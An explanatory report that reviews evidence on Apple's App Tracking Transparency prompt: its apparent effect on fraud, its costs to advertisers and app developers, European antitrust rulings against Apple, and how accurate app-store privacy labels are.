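If the prompt works by cutting off personal data, it should reduce only the kinds of fraud that need such data. A ten-point higher share of iPhone users was associated with 5.5 percent fewer complaints about credit reports and 5.7 percent fewer about debt collection, where identity theft often surfaces. Bian and colleagues found no significant change for student loans or mortgages, but those estimates are too imprecise to show much of a contrast. The margin of error for mortgages runs from a 6.7 percent fall to a 1.3 percent rise, which includes the 5.5 percent fall they found for credit reports.

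For a sharper test, Bian and colleagues split the FTC complaints by whether the victim's account contained words such as "fraud", "identity" or "data breach". Identity theft complaints with such a word fell by 7.2 percent, and those without did not change. In the Consumer Sentinel Network, complaints with such a word fell by 2.7 percent and those without fell by 0.4 percent. The lack of change in identity theft complaints without a listed word does not fit the theory well, because every complaint in that database is about identity theft, so these should have fallen too.

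Bian and colleagues also found that after the prompt, the monthly chance of a cyber incident fell by 4.9 percentage points at firms with an app, relative to firms without one. That is about half the average rate of 9.7 percent. Breaches and data misuse accounted for almost all of the drop, while incidents such as lost devices barely changed. The size of the drop is surprising, because the prompt limits what apps pass to outsiders but does not stop a hacker from breaking into a bank. Firms with apps probably differ from other firms in ways such as size, and better security at those firms would produce the same drop.

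On criminal forums, posts about Apple products fell by 34 percent after the prompt compared with posts on subjects such as drugs and weapons. Posts on subjects that depend on personal data, such as identity theft, fell by about 21 percent, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The data cover millions of posts, but the posts are only loosely linked to advertising. One Apple post that Bian and colleagues cite comes from someone who had obtained people's Apple account details by phishing (tricking them into handing the details over), which the prompt does not prevent.

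Between 2020 and 2023, dark-web prices for stolen data that probably came from mobile use rose about 60 percent relative to other listings, as expected if the prompt had reduced supply. But the data cover only two points in time, so they can't show whether prices were already diverging before the prompt. The goods were mostly stolen accounts for services such as PayPal and Netflix rather than advertising profiles. Bian and colleagues call their dark-web evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

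### The opposite experiment

In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, adopted rules requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before sharing sensitive data such as browsing history. Congress repealed the rules in 2017, before they fully took effect. If less data sharing reduces fraud, the repeal should have increased fraud.

Bian and colleagues measured how much data the 12 largest providers with apps collected and shared, then compared places according to which providers served them. After the repeal, complaints rose more where providers collected more, by 3.9 to 5.7 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. This test includes no iPhone users, so it avoids the concern that fraudsters switched to Android.

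The evidence from the repeal also has problems. The measure of data collection comes from App Store privacy labels, which did not exist until December 2020, so it describes providers' practices years after the repeal. The repeal also removed a rule that providers expected but were not yet following. The credit bureau Equifax had a huge data breach the same year, which set off a surge of complaints and makes the repeal's effect harder to isolate. When Bian and colleagues added up the data types across all of a provider's apps instead of averaging them, their strictest comparison showed a 2.4 percent rise that was not statistically significant.

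### Richer places and reluctant complainers

Apple customers tend to be richer and better educated than other people, and the study period overlaps with the pandemic, when relief payments attracted a lot of fraud. If that fraud hit poorer areas harder, the prompt would appear to reduce fraud even if it had no effect. The table shows how the estimated fall in complaints for a roughly ten-point higher share of iPhone users changes with the data and the adjustments.

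| Comparison | Fall in complaints |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.1% |
| Adjusted for age and sex | 4.4% |
| Adjusted for income, education and unemployment | 3.4% |
| Without complaints about the three main credit bureaus | 4.1% |
| Weighted for areas where victims complain less | 6.9% |
| Extended to the end of 2024 | 10.0% |
| FTC identity theft complaints | 2.5% |
| All Consumer Sentinel complaints | 1.1% |

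Adjusting for income, education and unemployment removes almost half of the effect, but the rest is still statistically significant. Bian and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the prompt had arrived in April or December 2020, when relief payments went out, and found no significant fall. However, the margin of error for the April test includes a false effect of 3.4 percent, so differences between areas could also explain the rest of the effect.

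They interpret the larger estimate for 2024 as a sign that the benefit is growing. But the longer comparison does not adjust for income, so the estimate could equally reflect richer and poorer areas diverging for other reasons.

Complaints are also an imperfect measure of fraud. About half of those in the CFPB database concern the three credit bureaus, partly because victims often discover fraud on their credit report and cannot tell which company leaked their details. Others may be about ordinary mistakes, since the words used to mark a complaint as potentially related to fraud include "incorrect", "wrong" and "missing".

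People in heavily Black and Hispanic areas are also less likely to complain when they are defrauded. Giving their complaints more weight raises the estimate to 6.9 percent, assuming the prompt did not change anyone's willingness to complain.

The main estimate is also suspiciously large. It implies that, in a zip code with the average share of iPhones, the prompt prevented a quarter of all complaints to the CFPB, including those about mortgages and student loans. The income-adjusted estimate implies about 15 percent. The Consumer Sentinel figure implies about 5 percent, which is easier to believe, although Consumer Sentinel includes many complaints that have nothing to do with personal data.

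### Why the estimate kept changing

In June 2023, Bian and colleagues reported that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of iPhone users reduced financial fraud complaints by 2.63 percent, or 3.21 percent after scaling for users who refused tracking. By July 2024, they had raised these estimates to 13.3 and 16 percent. The current estimates are 6.1 and 7.3 percent.

Most of the difference probably comes from how they handled zip codes with no complaints, which is most of them in any given month. The 2023 headline estimate used the logarithm of one plus the number of complaints, because zero has no logarithm. When counts are small, changes in that quantity don't approximate percentage changes. If a zip code goes from one complaint every ten months to one every twenty, its complaints fall by 50 percent, but the average of the logarithm falls from 0.069 to 0.035, which someone reading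 the change as a percentage would call a 3.5 percent fall.

The 13.3 percent seems to come from a different calculation in the 2023 draft, which gave the fall as 0.93 complaints per 1,000 residents. That is impossible, since the average was only 0.07 per 1,000. If the figure was per 100,000 residents, the fall was 0.93 from an average of 7, or 13.3 percent. The 2025 model is the most suitable of the three because it estimates proportional changes directly and handles zeros. Bian and colleagues also dropped 2,147 zip codes with erratic complaint numbers, but including them changes the estimate only to 5.9 percent.

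The paper by Bian and colleagues has received little outside scrutiny. EFF, an American digital-rights group, called the 2023 version "small but promising" and asked for more research. It also objected to the use of data from SafeGraph, which it accuses of collecting personal data unethically, but did not think this undermined the results. The economics index IDEAS lists no replication and only one paper that cites the study, an analysis of phishing victims.

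### How fraud could fall while data collection continued

Apps still collected plenty of data after the prompt, and large companies could still combine data from their own products. Fraud could fall anyway if it depends less on how much data exists than on how many companies hold it. Google and Facebook know a great deal about their users, but they have little reason to sell a list of lonely pensioners to sweepstakes scammers. A small broker might, and Kollnig and colleagues concluded that the prompt made tracking harder for such brokers, which had relied on the identifier to combine records.

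Complaints fell more where local banks' apps shared more data with outside firms, which supports this explanation because the prompt had more sharing to interrupt there. Where the apps shared an average amount of data, a ten-percentage-point higher share of iPhone users was associated with about 5.9 percent fewer complaints. Each standard deviation of extra sharing increased that reduction by about 1.9 percentage points.

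Any such benefit is small compared with the growth in fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Follow The Money* (2026) counts about 6.5 million fraud reports to the FTC in 2024, up from just over 325,000 in 2001. According to the OECD, about 70 percent of jurisdictions with data reported more financial scams in 2024 than in 2023.

If the prompt did reduce fraud, it gave users a protection that app makers had little reason to provide themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy* explains that companies keep the profit from using or selling the data they collect, while consumers usually bear the losses from later identity theft or fraud and can rarely trace them back to the company responsible. An app that stopped supplying data to brokers would lose revenue, and its users would never know about the frauds they had avoided. Apple could impose the restriction because it set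 the rules for every app on the iPhone, including those whose makers would never have chosen it.

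## Apple's tracking prompt: who gained, who lost and what regulators did

Apple can restrict other companies' apps because it decides what software may do on an iPhone. It also competes with some of those companies. It sells advertisements in its App Store and earns commission on some in-app purchases and subscriptions. A company in that position can write a rule that both protects its users and weakens its rivals.

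France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, points out that the prompt hardly restricts Apple itself, which has so much first-party data that it does not depend on tracking. Advertisers who get worse results elsewhere therefore have a reason to spend more with Apple, and developers who earn less from advertising have a reason to sell subscriptions and extras instead. Apple would earn commission on those sales, whereas it generally takes no share of publishers' advertising revenue, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*.

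*Harming Competition and Consumers Under the Guise of Protecting Privacy* (Sokol and Zhu, 2022) adds that the prompt makes leaving the iPhone more expensive, presumably because people would have to pay for their apps again on Android. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funded the paper and had a lot to lose from the prompt. A company that cared only about privacy might have written the same rule, so Apple's motives are hard to infer from it, and it is easier to study who gained and who lost.

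### Shops that relied on Facebook's data

Meta expected the prompt to cost it $10 billion in revenue in the first year, according to Dachwitz's *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (2026). Heise online's *Reject app tracking* reports that Meta later adapted its advertising system.

Many of the shops that advertised with Meta had fewer ways to adapt. Suppose someone taps a shoe advertisement on Instagram and buys the shoes in the shop's app. Before Apple introduced the prompt, the shop could report the sale to Meta along with the phone's advertising identifier. Meta could match the sale to the person who saw the advertisement and learn what kind of person buys shoes. If the buyer refuses tracking, Meta can't make the match and has to estimate.

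Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, measured the prompt's effect on advertising on Meta by comparing campaigns aimed at sales with campaigns aimed at clicks. Meta needs data from outside its own services to find likely buyers, but it can find people likely to click from their activity on Facebook and Instagram. The click rate of sales campaigns fell 37.1 percent relative to the same advertisers' click campaigns, a loss of about five clicks per 1,000 views from a starting rate of about 14. Before the prompt, the two types of campaign had followed similar trends. Clicks happen on Meta's own services, so the prompt could not distort the count of clicks as it could the count of sales.

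Advertisers moved some of their money. Among those that relied most on Meta, Google's market share rose by 4.8 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on whether one counts spending, clicks or views, while TikTok's did not rise.

To estimate lost revenue, Aridor and colleagues split 1,801 online shops into two halves by the share of revenue that came from Facebook and Instagram visitors before the prompt. Over the next 18 months, the more dependent half lost 22.3 percent of its orders and 39.4 percent of its revenue relative to the other half. Smaller shops accounted for most of the decline. In data from a different group of shops, the losses came mainly from new customers rather than returning ones.

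The estimated 39 percent fall in revenue looks too large. Visitors from Facebook and Instagram brought in only 4 percent of revenue at the average shop and 1 percent at the median shop. The more dependent half of shops must therefore have got about 7 or 8 percent of their revenue from these visitors, so even losing all of those sales would not have cut revenue by 39 percent. The records may explain part of the mismatch, because they credit each sale to the last site the buyer came from. If someone sees an advertisement on Instagram and later finds the shop through a search, the sale is credited to the search. The comparison may also overstate the total harm, because some shoppers who don't see a more dependent shop's advertisement may buy from a less dependent shop instead. Total sales don't change in that case, but the difference between the two groups grows by both the first shop's loss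 and the second shop's gain.

In the version that *Management Science* accepted in 2025, Aridor and colleagues estimate that relative revenue fell by 8 to 40 percent, depending on the method. The lower end fits the shops' recorded dependence on Meta much better.

An entrepreneurship centre at UCLA, a privacy programme at the Law & Economics Center and the Marketing Science Institute funded the research. One of the five authors, Maximilian Kaiser, is also director of data science at Grips Intelligence, the analytics firm that supplied the revenue data. According to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025), the French competition authority used the findings to reject Apple's argument that the prompt had not hurt advertisers.

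### Did Apple gain?

Google is the clearest winner in these data. The data cover only Meta, Google and TikTok, so they can't show whether advertisers also moved money to Apple.

Other evidence on Apple's advertising business is thin. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that the privacy changes had created a "windfall" for it, in an article cited by LexBlog (2025) in its account of the French case. But the report had no comparison group, and Apple's advertising sales might have grown anyway. The Italian competition authority concluded that Apple could collect more valuable data than other developers, which favoured its own advertising, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*. That conclusion does not show how much money moved to Apple.

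There is better evidence that Apple gained from sales inside apps. In a London School of Economics paper, *Is data privacy a losing game?*, Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu (2026) compared the top 5,000 games on iPhones and Android phones in the United States from 2020 to 2023. The prompt raised iPhone games' revenue and revenue per user but hardly changed the number of users. Games earned more by redesigning their menus of in-game purchases and releasing more major updates, not by raising prices or putting features behind a paywall. If the revenue figures cover only what players spend, as estimates of this type usually do, they leave out any advertising income the games lost.

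Duch-Brown and colleagues count Apple and established game companies among the winners. Kesler found that hardly any apps started charging after the prompt. The two results are compatible because the extra money came from games that already sold things.

### All apps or the biggest games

Duch-Brown and colleagues also found that the prompt made the games market more concentrated, with the largest companies taking a bigger share, and reduced the entry of new games. By contrast, Cheyre and colleagues found in the June 2026 version of their study that the number of apps in Apple's store fell at first but soon recovered, and that the app ecosystem as a whole remained stable. The two studies looked at very different sets of apps.

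| | Cheyre and colleagues | Duch-Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | All apps in both stores | Top 5,000 games, US data |
| Period | 18 months around April 2021 | 2020 to 2023 |
| Comparison group | Similar Android apps | Android games |
| Measures | New apps, removals, updates, outside code, ratings | Revenue, users, concentration, new games |

Cheyre and colleagues found that after the prompt, the number of new iPhone apps fell by about 16 percent relative to Android, and removals rose by about 7 percent. Most of the fall in new apps came immediately, and the number recovered within weeks, which is consistent with developers pausing to adapt. An iPhone app's chance of an update in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points, from a typical 6.8 percent.

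The average number of advertising libraries per app fell by 0.09, from about 1.1. The number of libraries that find the highest bidder for an advertising space fell by 0.04, from about 0.2. Cheyre and colleagues call these changes trivial because they are small compared with the differences between apps, though the second is a fall of a fifth. The fall in new apps was above their threshold for a trivial change.

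Most of the apps in Cheyre and colleagues' sample have few users, and in 89 percent of the monthly records the app received no new ratings. The number of apps in a store can therefore hold steady while revenue shifts towards a few large companies. The study did not measure developers' profits or advertising revenue, and it explicitly excluded competition in advertising. Its results are good evidence against the advertising industry's prediction that free apps would disappear, but they don't show much about whether the prompt favoured big companies.

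The two studies conflict on one point, how the prompt affected new apps. Cheyre and colleagues found that new apps became more likely to reach the top charts, whereas Duch-Brown and colleagues found fewer newcomers among games. The results differ possibly because Cheyre and colleagues observed less than a year after the prompt, and an established company's advantage may take longer to appear. Games may also differ from other apps, because many new games rely on targeted advertisements to find players. Both studies use Android as the unaffected comparison group, but the prompt would have affected Android too if advertisers moved money there from iPhones.

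### Two screens for rivals, one for Apple

European regulators objected to Apple making other companies ask people about tracking more often, and in harsher terms, than Apple asked about its own advertising, but not to asking itself.

European privacy law already requires apps to get consent before using personal data for targeted advertising. Apple's prompt does not satisfy that law, so developers have to show their own consent screen as well. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, a user could refuse tracking once but had to agree twice. Suppose half of all users agree to any screen, regardless of their previous answer. A quarter would then agree to both of a developer's screens, while half would agree to Apple's single screen. The real gap is probably smaller, since people who agree to the first screen are more likely to agree to the second.

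Apple introduced its single screen, headed "Personalized Advertising", with iOS 15. Before that, Apple did not ask for consent in its own apps, and the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined it for this.

Apple's prompt for other companies showed a raised hand and used the word "tracking", while the wording and design of its own request made people more likely to agree, according to Dachwitz's summary of the German findings.

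Apple told Reuters in September 2026 that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). This is true under Apple's definition of tracking, but the rule costs Apple very little and can cost a small publisher much of its income.

The best evidence that Apple could have avoided the double standard comes from the CNIL, whose job is to protect privacy rather than competition. It told the competition authority that Apple could easily adapt its prompt to collect the consent the law requires, and that this small change would keep users' existing protection. If so, the second screen, which harmed rivals, did nothing for privacy. Apple's main protection, withholding the identifier until the user agrees, did not depend on that screen.

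### Fines, commitments and a lawsuit

In March 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023. It found that the prompt's aim was legitimate, but that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate and particularly harmed small publishers. The authority also ordered Apple to publish a summary of the decision on its website for seven days, but not to redesign the prompt. Apple appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude from the case the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, but it had not yet ruled on the main issues, according to an online tracker, *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

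The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. It considered Apple "super-dominant" in distributing iPhone apps and objected that Apple had imposed its terms unilaterally. Like the French authority, it concluded that Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers get consent in a single step. Apple said it would appeal and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

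In Germany, associations of advertisers, newspapers and digital companies, including one that Meta belongs to, had complained about the prompt. In February 2025 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, gave its preliminary view that Apple might be favouring itself illegally. In August 2026 it closed the case by making Apple's promised changes binding. Apple still considers its original rules lawful (MacTech, 2026).

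The German commitments last seven years, and a trustee will monitor them, according to Reuters. Pixel Envy's *After Regulator's Investigation, Apple Will Make Changes to App Tracking Transparency Prompts* quotes the authority as saying that Apple must make its own consent screens and those for other apps neutral in content, wording and layout. Developers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they rely on personalised advertising. PPC Land lists three ways for them to avoid asking the same person twice, including adding a button to Apple's prompt that leads to the consent request required by law. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) said that the authority's findings give companies a substantial basis for claiming damages from Apple.

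Poland's competition authority, UOKiK, opened a case in November 2025 to examine whether Apple was imposing unfair terms under the guise of protecting data (*Is Apple restricting competition?*, 2025). It also suspected that the prompt misled people about how well it protected them. UOKiK issued a binding decision on 19 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) reports that Apple committed to clearer and more neutral notices without the word "tracking", and to appointing an independent liaison officer to handle publishers' complaints. The changes take effect within two months of the decision becoming final.

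In September 2026 a company representing thousands of app developers in Britain filed a £2 billion compensation claim against Apple at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, according to The News International's *Apple hit with £2bn UK lawsuit over app tracking rules* (2026). The claimants say that the double consent requirement cut their revenue while Apple's own advertising business kept growing. Ann Pope, a former senior official at Britain's competition regulator, leads the case. She said that privacy protection should apply fairly and let businesses of all sizes compete on equal terms, as quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple faces £2bn claim from UK app developers over App Tracking Transparency* (2026).

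### What the remedies do to privacy

In November 2025 Apple warned that "intense pressure could force us to withdraw this feature" in Europe and blamed the "data tracking industry" for opposing its efforts, according to *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). Withdrawal would probably harm privacy more than any of the changes regulators have obtained, because apps could again read the identifier by default. Apple has since agreed to redesign the prompt in Germany and Poland instead.

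The redesign leaves the default in place. Even if it doubled the share of people who agree when asked, from the 36 percent that Kraft and colleagues measured in the United States to 72 percent, only about a third of iPhone advertising space would be trackable, because many people have switched off tracking requests completely. That is less than half the share before the prompt. German users may behave differently from American ones, but those who have switched off requests will not see the new screens.

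Dachwitz expects the requests to become longer and more complicated, so people who do see them may find them harder to understand. The 4,000-character allowance is about 600 words, while Apple's prompt used to include a single sentence from the developer. Someone with 30 apps that all used the full allowance would need more than an hour to read the explanations. The companies that write them also earn more if people agree. In Vila and colleagues' model of privacy policies, more companies misuse data when checking takes more effort.

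Combining the two consent requests spares users a second interruption, and the French authority thought that multiple pop-ups made apps excessively complex to use. But combining them also removes a second chance to refuse.

Andreas Mundt, who heads the Bundeskartellamt, said that Apple is allowed to protect its users beyond what the law requires, according to iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026). Dachwitz quotes him as saying that the aim is a free and informed choice, not the highest possible consent rate. Removing the raised hand fits that aim, because the symbol warns users rather than informing them. It is harder to see how removing the word "tracking" makes anyone better informed, because it is the ordinary name for what app publishers were asking to do, even if they found it alarming. The changes also do not address the Polish authority's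 suspicion that people overestimate their protection.

Regulators could also have ended the double standard by requiring Apple to show the raised hand when asking about its own advertising. This would have treated everyone equally without making it easier for other companies to get consent. EPIC, an American privacy group, has urged competition authorities to consider the need for tighter limits on tracking. The complaints came mostly from companies that wanted to track more people, so, unsurprisingly, the remedies mainly relaxed the requirements for developers.

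Apple's deadline in Germany is around mid-December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many more people will agree to tracking. The new screens will at first appear only in Germany and Poland, so researchers will be able to compare consent rates there with those in neighbouring countries that keep the old prompt.

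## Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required apps to carry privacy labels so that buyers can compare them before installing one. The labels depend on buyers using them, whereas the tracking prompt limits one kind of data collection whether or not buyers think about privacy. If the labels are accurate and people read them, they solve the lemons problem, because buyers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

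### How developers fill in a label

Apple's label sorts data into three groups. "Data Used to Track You" covers data used for tracking as Apple defines it, "Data Linked to You" covers data tied to the user's identity, and "Data Not Linked to You" covers the rest. A developer who collects nothing can show "Data Not Collected" instead. Within each group, developers choose from 14 categories, such as location or contact details. The store page shows the groups and categories, but people have to tap "See Details" to find the exact items collected and what most of them are for.

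Google has required a similar label, called Data Safety, since July 2022. It lists the data an app collects and the data it shares with third parties (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023, *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*). It also shows whether the app encrypts data while sending it and whether users can ask for their data to be deleted. Google does not count data as shared if it goes to a company that processes it for the developer, or if the user explicitly agreed to share it. An app can therefore send data to several outside firms and truthfully report sharing none.

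Both stores rely on developers' own answers to a questionnaire. Kesler and colleagues call this an honour system, because neither store automatically checks a label when a developer submits an app. The stores may check labels by hand later, mostly after complaints from users, researchers or journalists. Penalties range from an order to correct the label to a ban on the developer. But neither company reveals how it verifies labels, and the evidence that they remove apps is anecdotal.

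Some developers nevertheless treat Apple's approval as a check. One developer quoted in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) said that after approval "we just assume it's good to go".

Labels also spread slowly, since apps already in Apple's store needed one only at their next update. According to Alsahdi and colleagues, 42 percent of apps in the store had one in July 2021. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found in *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS* that only half of the Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads had a label in November 2022, four months after Google's deadline. For the first few years, someone comparing two apps often found that one had no label.

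### Do buyers avoid apps with bad labels?

The best evidence that buyers respond to privacy labels comes from *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023). (Bian and Tang also worked on the fraud study.) They compared the iPhone and Android versions of 7,692 popular American apps, using weekly estimates of downloads and revenue from January 2020 to August 2021. Only iPhone users saw labels during that period. Apps got their labels on different dates, which helps separate the effect of labels from events that affected all iPhones at once.

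After an app got its label, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14 percent relative to the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15 percent. The fall in downloads was statistically significant only for apps whose labels disclosed tracking. It was larger for apps that collected more data for advertising, but not for apps that collected more of the data they needed to work. Users reacted less when an app was hard to replace. Apps in the top tenth of their category by market share lost about six percentage points less than the others.

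Bian, Ma and Tang also looked at 1,284 apps that were popular in all ten countries they studied. Downloads rose for the apps that collected the least data and fell for those that collected the most, though these estimates are imprecise. If the pattern is real, labels moved some customers from invasive apps to private ones, which is how competition on privacy is supposed to work.

But the 14 percent is a fall relative to Android downloads, not a drop in iPhone downloads themselves. After allowing for general trends, the regression shows Android downloads about 23 percent higher after the label date and iPhone downloads about 7 percent higher. Developers probably update growing apps more often, which would explain why both rose. The estimate therefore assumes that the iPhone version would otherwise have grown as fast as the Android one. This assumption has some support, because Bian, Ma and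 Tang found no effect when they repeated the analysis with false label dates one or two years earlier.

A bigger problem is that the study period includes four months of the tracking prompt, which also affected only iPhones. Once developers could no longer aim advertisements precisely at likely users, they probably attracted fewer new ones. The apps that relied most on tracking would have lost the most, which is the same pattern labels would produce. The prompt can't explain the whole effect, because the gap between the two versions opened as soon as the label appeared, months before the prompt for most apps. But the gap kept widening, and the prompt may have caused much of that.

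Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found a far smaller response. They followed the top 100 iPhone apps in each of 22 categories and used store rankings as a measure of demand. Free apps whose labels disclosed tracking ranked about 0.5 percent lower in their category in the 30 days after the label appeared than in the 30 days before. An app in 50th place would slip by a quarter of a place. If downloads are roughly inversely proportional to rank, that means about 0.5 percent fewer downloads. Paid apps showed no significant change.

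Garg and Telang could have found a smaller effect for several reasons. A loss that affected all labelled apps equally would not change their ranking. Their sample also includes only apps ranked both before and after the label, so it leaves out any that dropped off the list. And they studied the most popular apps for a single month, whereas Bian, Ma and Tang found that popular apps lost less and that the effect grew over time. Still, if invasive apps had lost 14 percent of their downloads while private apps lost none, the rankings should have moved by more than a fraction of a place, so the true effect is probably well below 14 percent.

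Interviews also suggest the effect is small. Lin and colleagues showed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users the labels of three apps and asked factual questions about them. Most of the Android users missed important information because they didn't tap to expand each line, and most were surprised by what Google's definitions leave out. Lin and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 24 iPhone users, most of whom had not known the labels existed.

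People do seem to react to a privacy label when shown one. In a survey by Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024), *I would not install an app with this label*, many details on Apple's labels made people see an app as riskier and feel less willing to install it. Answers about hypothetical apps probably overstate how much labels affect choices in the App Store, where Apple puts the label below the ratings and reviews. In May 2025 Bian, Ma and Tang registered a more direct test, *The Demand for Data Privacy*, which randomly assigns people to see a long privacy policy, a label or a tracking prompt for the same fictitious app.

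### What people pay for privacy

Android once showed users every permission an app requested before they could install it. Kummer and Schulte (2018), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, used these lists to study about 300,000 apps in 2012 and 2014. Demand for apps that requested sensitive permissions was up to 6 percent lower than for similar apps at the same price. Users were more cautious about health apps and others where they had more to lose.

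Free apps asked for more sensitive permissions than paid ones, so users could in effect choose between paying money and giving up data. Kummer and Schulte concluded that users valued privacy so little that charging a small price for a private app would not be viable in most cases.

Experiments suggest people will pay for privacy, but not much. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) showed online shoppers privacy ratings alongside search results, and the shoppers paid about 60 cents more, or 4 percent, on goods costing around $15 to buy from a more protective site. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) found that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would hand over their friends' email addresses for a free pizza, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

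People's stated concerns about privacy are also a poor predictor of their behavior. *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand*, a study of users of the Chinese payment app Alipay, found no relationship between how concerned they said they were about privacy and how often they let outside services use their data.

### How many labels are false

Among the updated apps that Kollnig and colleagues tested in October 2021, 22.2 percent of labels listed no data collection. Of the apps with these labels, 80.2 percent contained at least one tracking library, and 68.6 percent sent data to a known tracking company as soon as the researchers opened them.

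The 80.2 percent figure probably exaggerates the number of false labels. An app can include a library without using it, and the most common library on the researchers' list was Apple's own tool for measuring advertisements. The 68.6 percent figure is stronger evidence because data did leave the phone. But most of these apps were obscure, and only three appeared in the App Store's charts.

Other estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. According to Lin and colleagues, one study of network traffic found that 16 percent of 1,687 iPhone apps sent data that their labels did not mention. Another found that 67 percent of 5,102 labels didn't match what the app did, but it also counted labels that left out a purpose. Khandelwal and colleagues compared about 100,000 apps with labels in both stores and found that more than half had inconsistent labels. Some of these apps may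 behave differently on iPhones and Android phones, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either label is false.

Kesler and colleagues tested one easily checked claim in the privacy labels of 852 popular apps available on both iPhones and Android phones. They recorded whether each label disclosed sending the phone's advertising identifier for advertising, then checked whether the app had sent it, using advertising records like those that Kraft and colleagues used to study the tracking prompt. They counted an app as breaking its label if the label did not disclose this but more than 5 percent of the app's advertising spaces came with an identifier.

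About 40 percent of the apps broke their label at least once in November 2023, 17 percent on Apple's store and 33 percent on Google's. Kesler and colleagues observed each app in up to 19 countries and through an average of seven firms that auction advertising space, so an app could have many chances to break its label. The average app broke its label in 11 percent of these combinations of country and firm on Apple's store and 29 percent on Google's.

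A false label probably does less harm on an iPhone than on an Android phone, because the iPhone user has separately allowed the tracking that the label leaves out. Android users see no prompt asking them to allow tracking.

It is unclear how many of these developers meant to mislead people. Kesler and colleagues suspect that many did, because the identifier brings in money and apps sent it in some places but not in others. But how often apps broke their labels also depended on which firm auctioned the ad space, so those firms' code may have caused some of the false labels.

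### When does an honest label pay?

Kesler and colleagues also estimated how much developers earn by sending an identifier that their label does not disclose. In the United States, an iPhone advertising space sells for 74 percent more with an identifier. If 60 percent of an app's spaces come with one, its average price is 0.6 × 1.74 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.44 times the price without, a gain of 44 percent. Apps that broke their labels gained an average of about 10 percent on Apple's store and 70 percent on Google's. The gain is smaller on iPhones at least partly because far fewer spaces come with an identifier, so the tracking prompt makes false labels less profitable.

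Suppose an app would earn $100 a year from advertising without the identifier. With a false label it earns $110 on Apple's store or $170 on Google's. If the store catches the developer, it removes the app for a while. Honesty pays when

*q > g / (s × (100 + g))*

where *q* is the chance that the store catches the developer within a year, *g* is the gain from the false label in dollars, and *s* is the share of a year's revenue that the developer loses. The table shows how likely detection must be.

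| Penalty | Apple (gain of 10%) | Google (gain of 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |
| Lose one month's revenue | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |
| Lose three months' revenue | 36% | Honesty never pays |
| Lose six months' revenue | 18% | 82% |
| Lose a year's revenue | 9% | 41% |
| Lose two years' revenue | 5% | 21% |

On Google's store, a penalty of less than about five months' revenue would not deter a developer from using a false label, even if detection were certain. Removal costs the developer more if the app also sells things. If the app earned another $100 a year from purchases, removing it for a year would deter false labels at detection rates of about 5 percent on Apple's store and 26 percent on Google's.

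Nobody outside the two companies knows the detection rates. Kesler and colleagues repeated their measurements in April 2024 and found slightly more apps violating their labels than five months earlier, so the risk of detection does not seem to have worried developers much.

Developers have more reason to lie on privacy labels when buyers care about privacy. If an iPhone app that admits to tracking people loses 14 percent of its downloads, and its advertising revenue falls in proportion, it earns about $95. It would earn $100 without tracking, so true labels would give its developer a reason to stop. But a developer who tracks people and hides it still earns $110. If buyers barely react, as Garg and Telang found, a developer who admits to tracking earns about $109 and has little reason to lie or to stop. On Google's store, an app that admits to tracking would earn $146 even after a 14 percent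 loss, so true labels alone would not make tracking unprofitable there.

### Did labels change what apps collect?

Few developers cut back on data collection and updated their labels to show it, though some should have if the labels made them compete on privacy. Bian, Ma and Tang tracked labels from July 2021 and found that in an average month 0.57 percent of apps added to the data they disclosed and 0.21 percent reduced it. Over a longer period, Alsahdi and colleagues found that fewer than 6 percent of 926,240 apps changed their label between July 2021 and October 2024. About 21,500 added tracking to their labels and about 4,500 removed it.

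These additions may reflect more tracking or more honest disclosure, just as the rise in disclosed collection that Kesler found may come partly from new labels. More than 14,000 apps dropped the claim that they collected nothing, and many had probably been collecting data all along. Alsahdi and colleagues cite earlier work that found that 97 percent of apps making that claim had a privacy policy that contradicted it. But some developers told them that they write one broad policy for several apps, so a policy may mention data that a particular app never collects.

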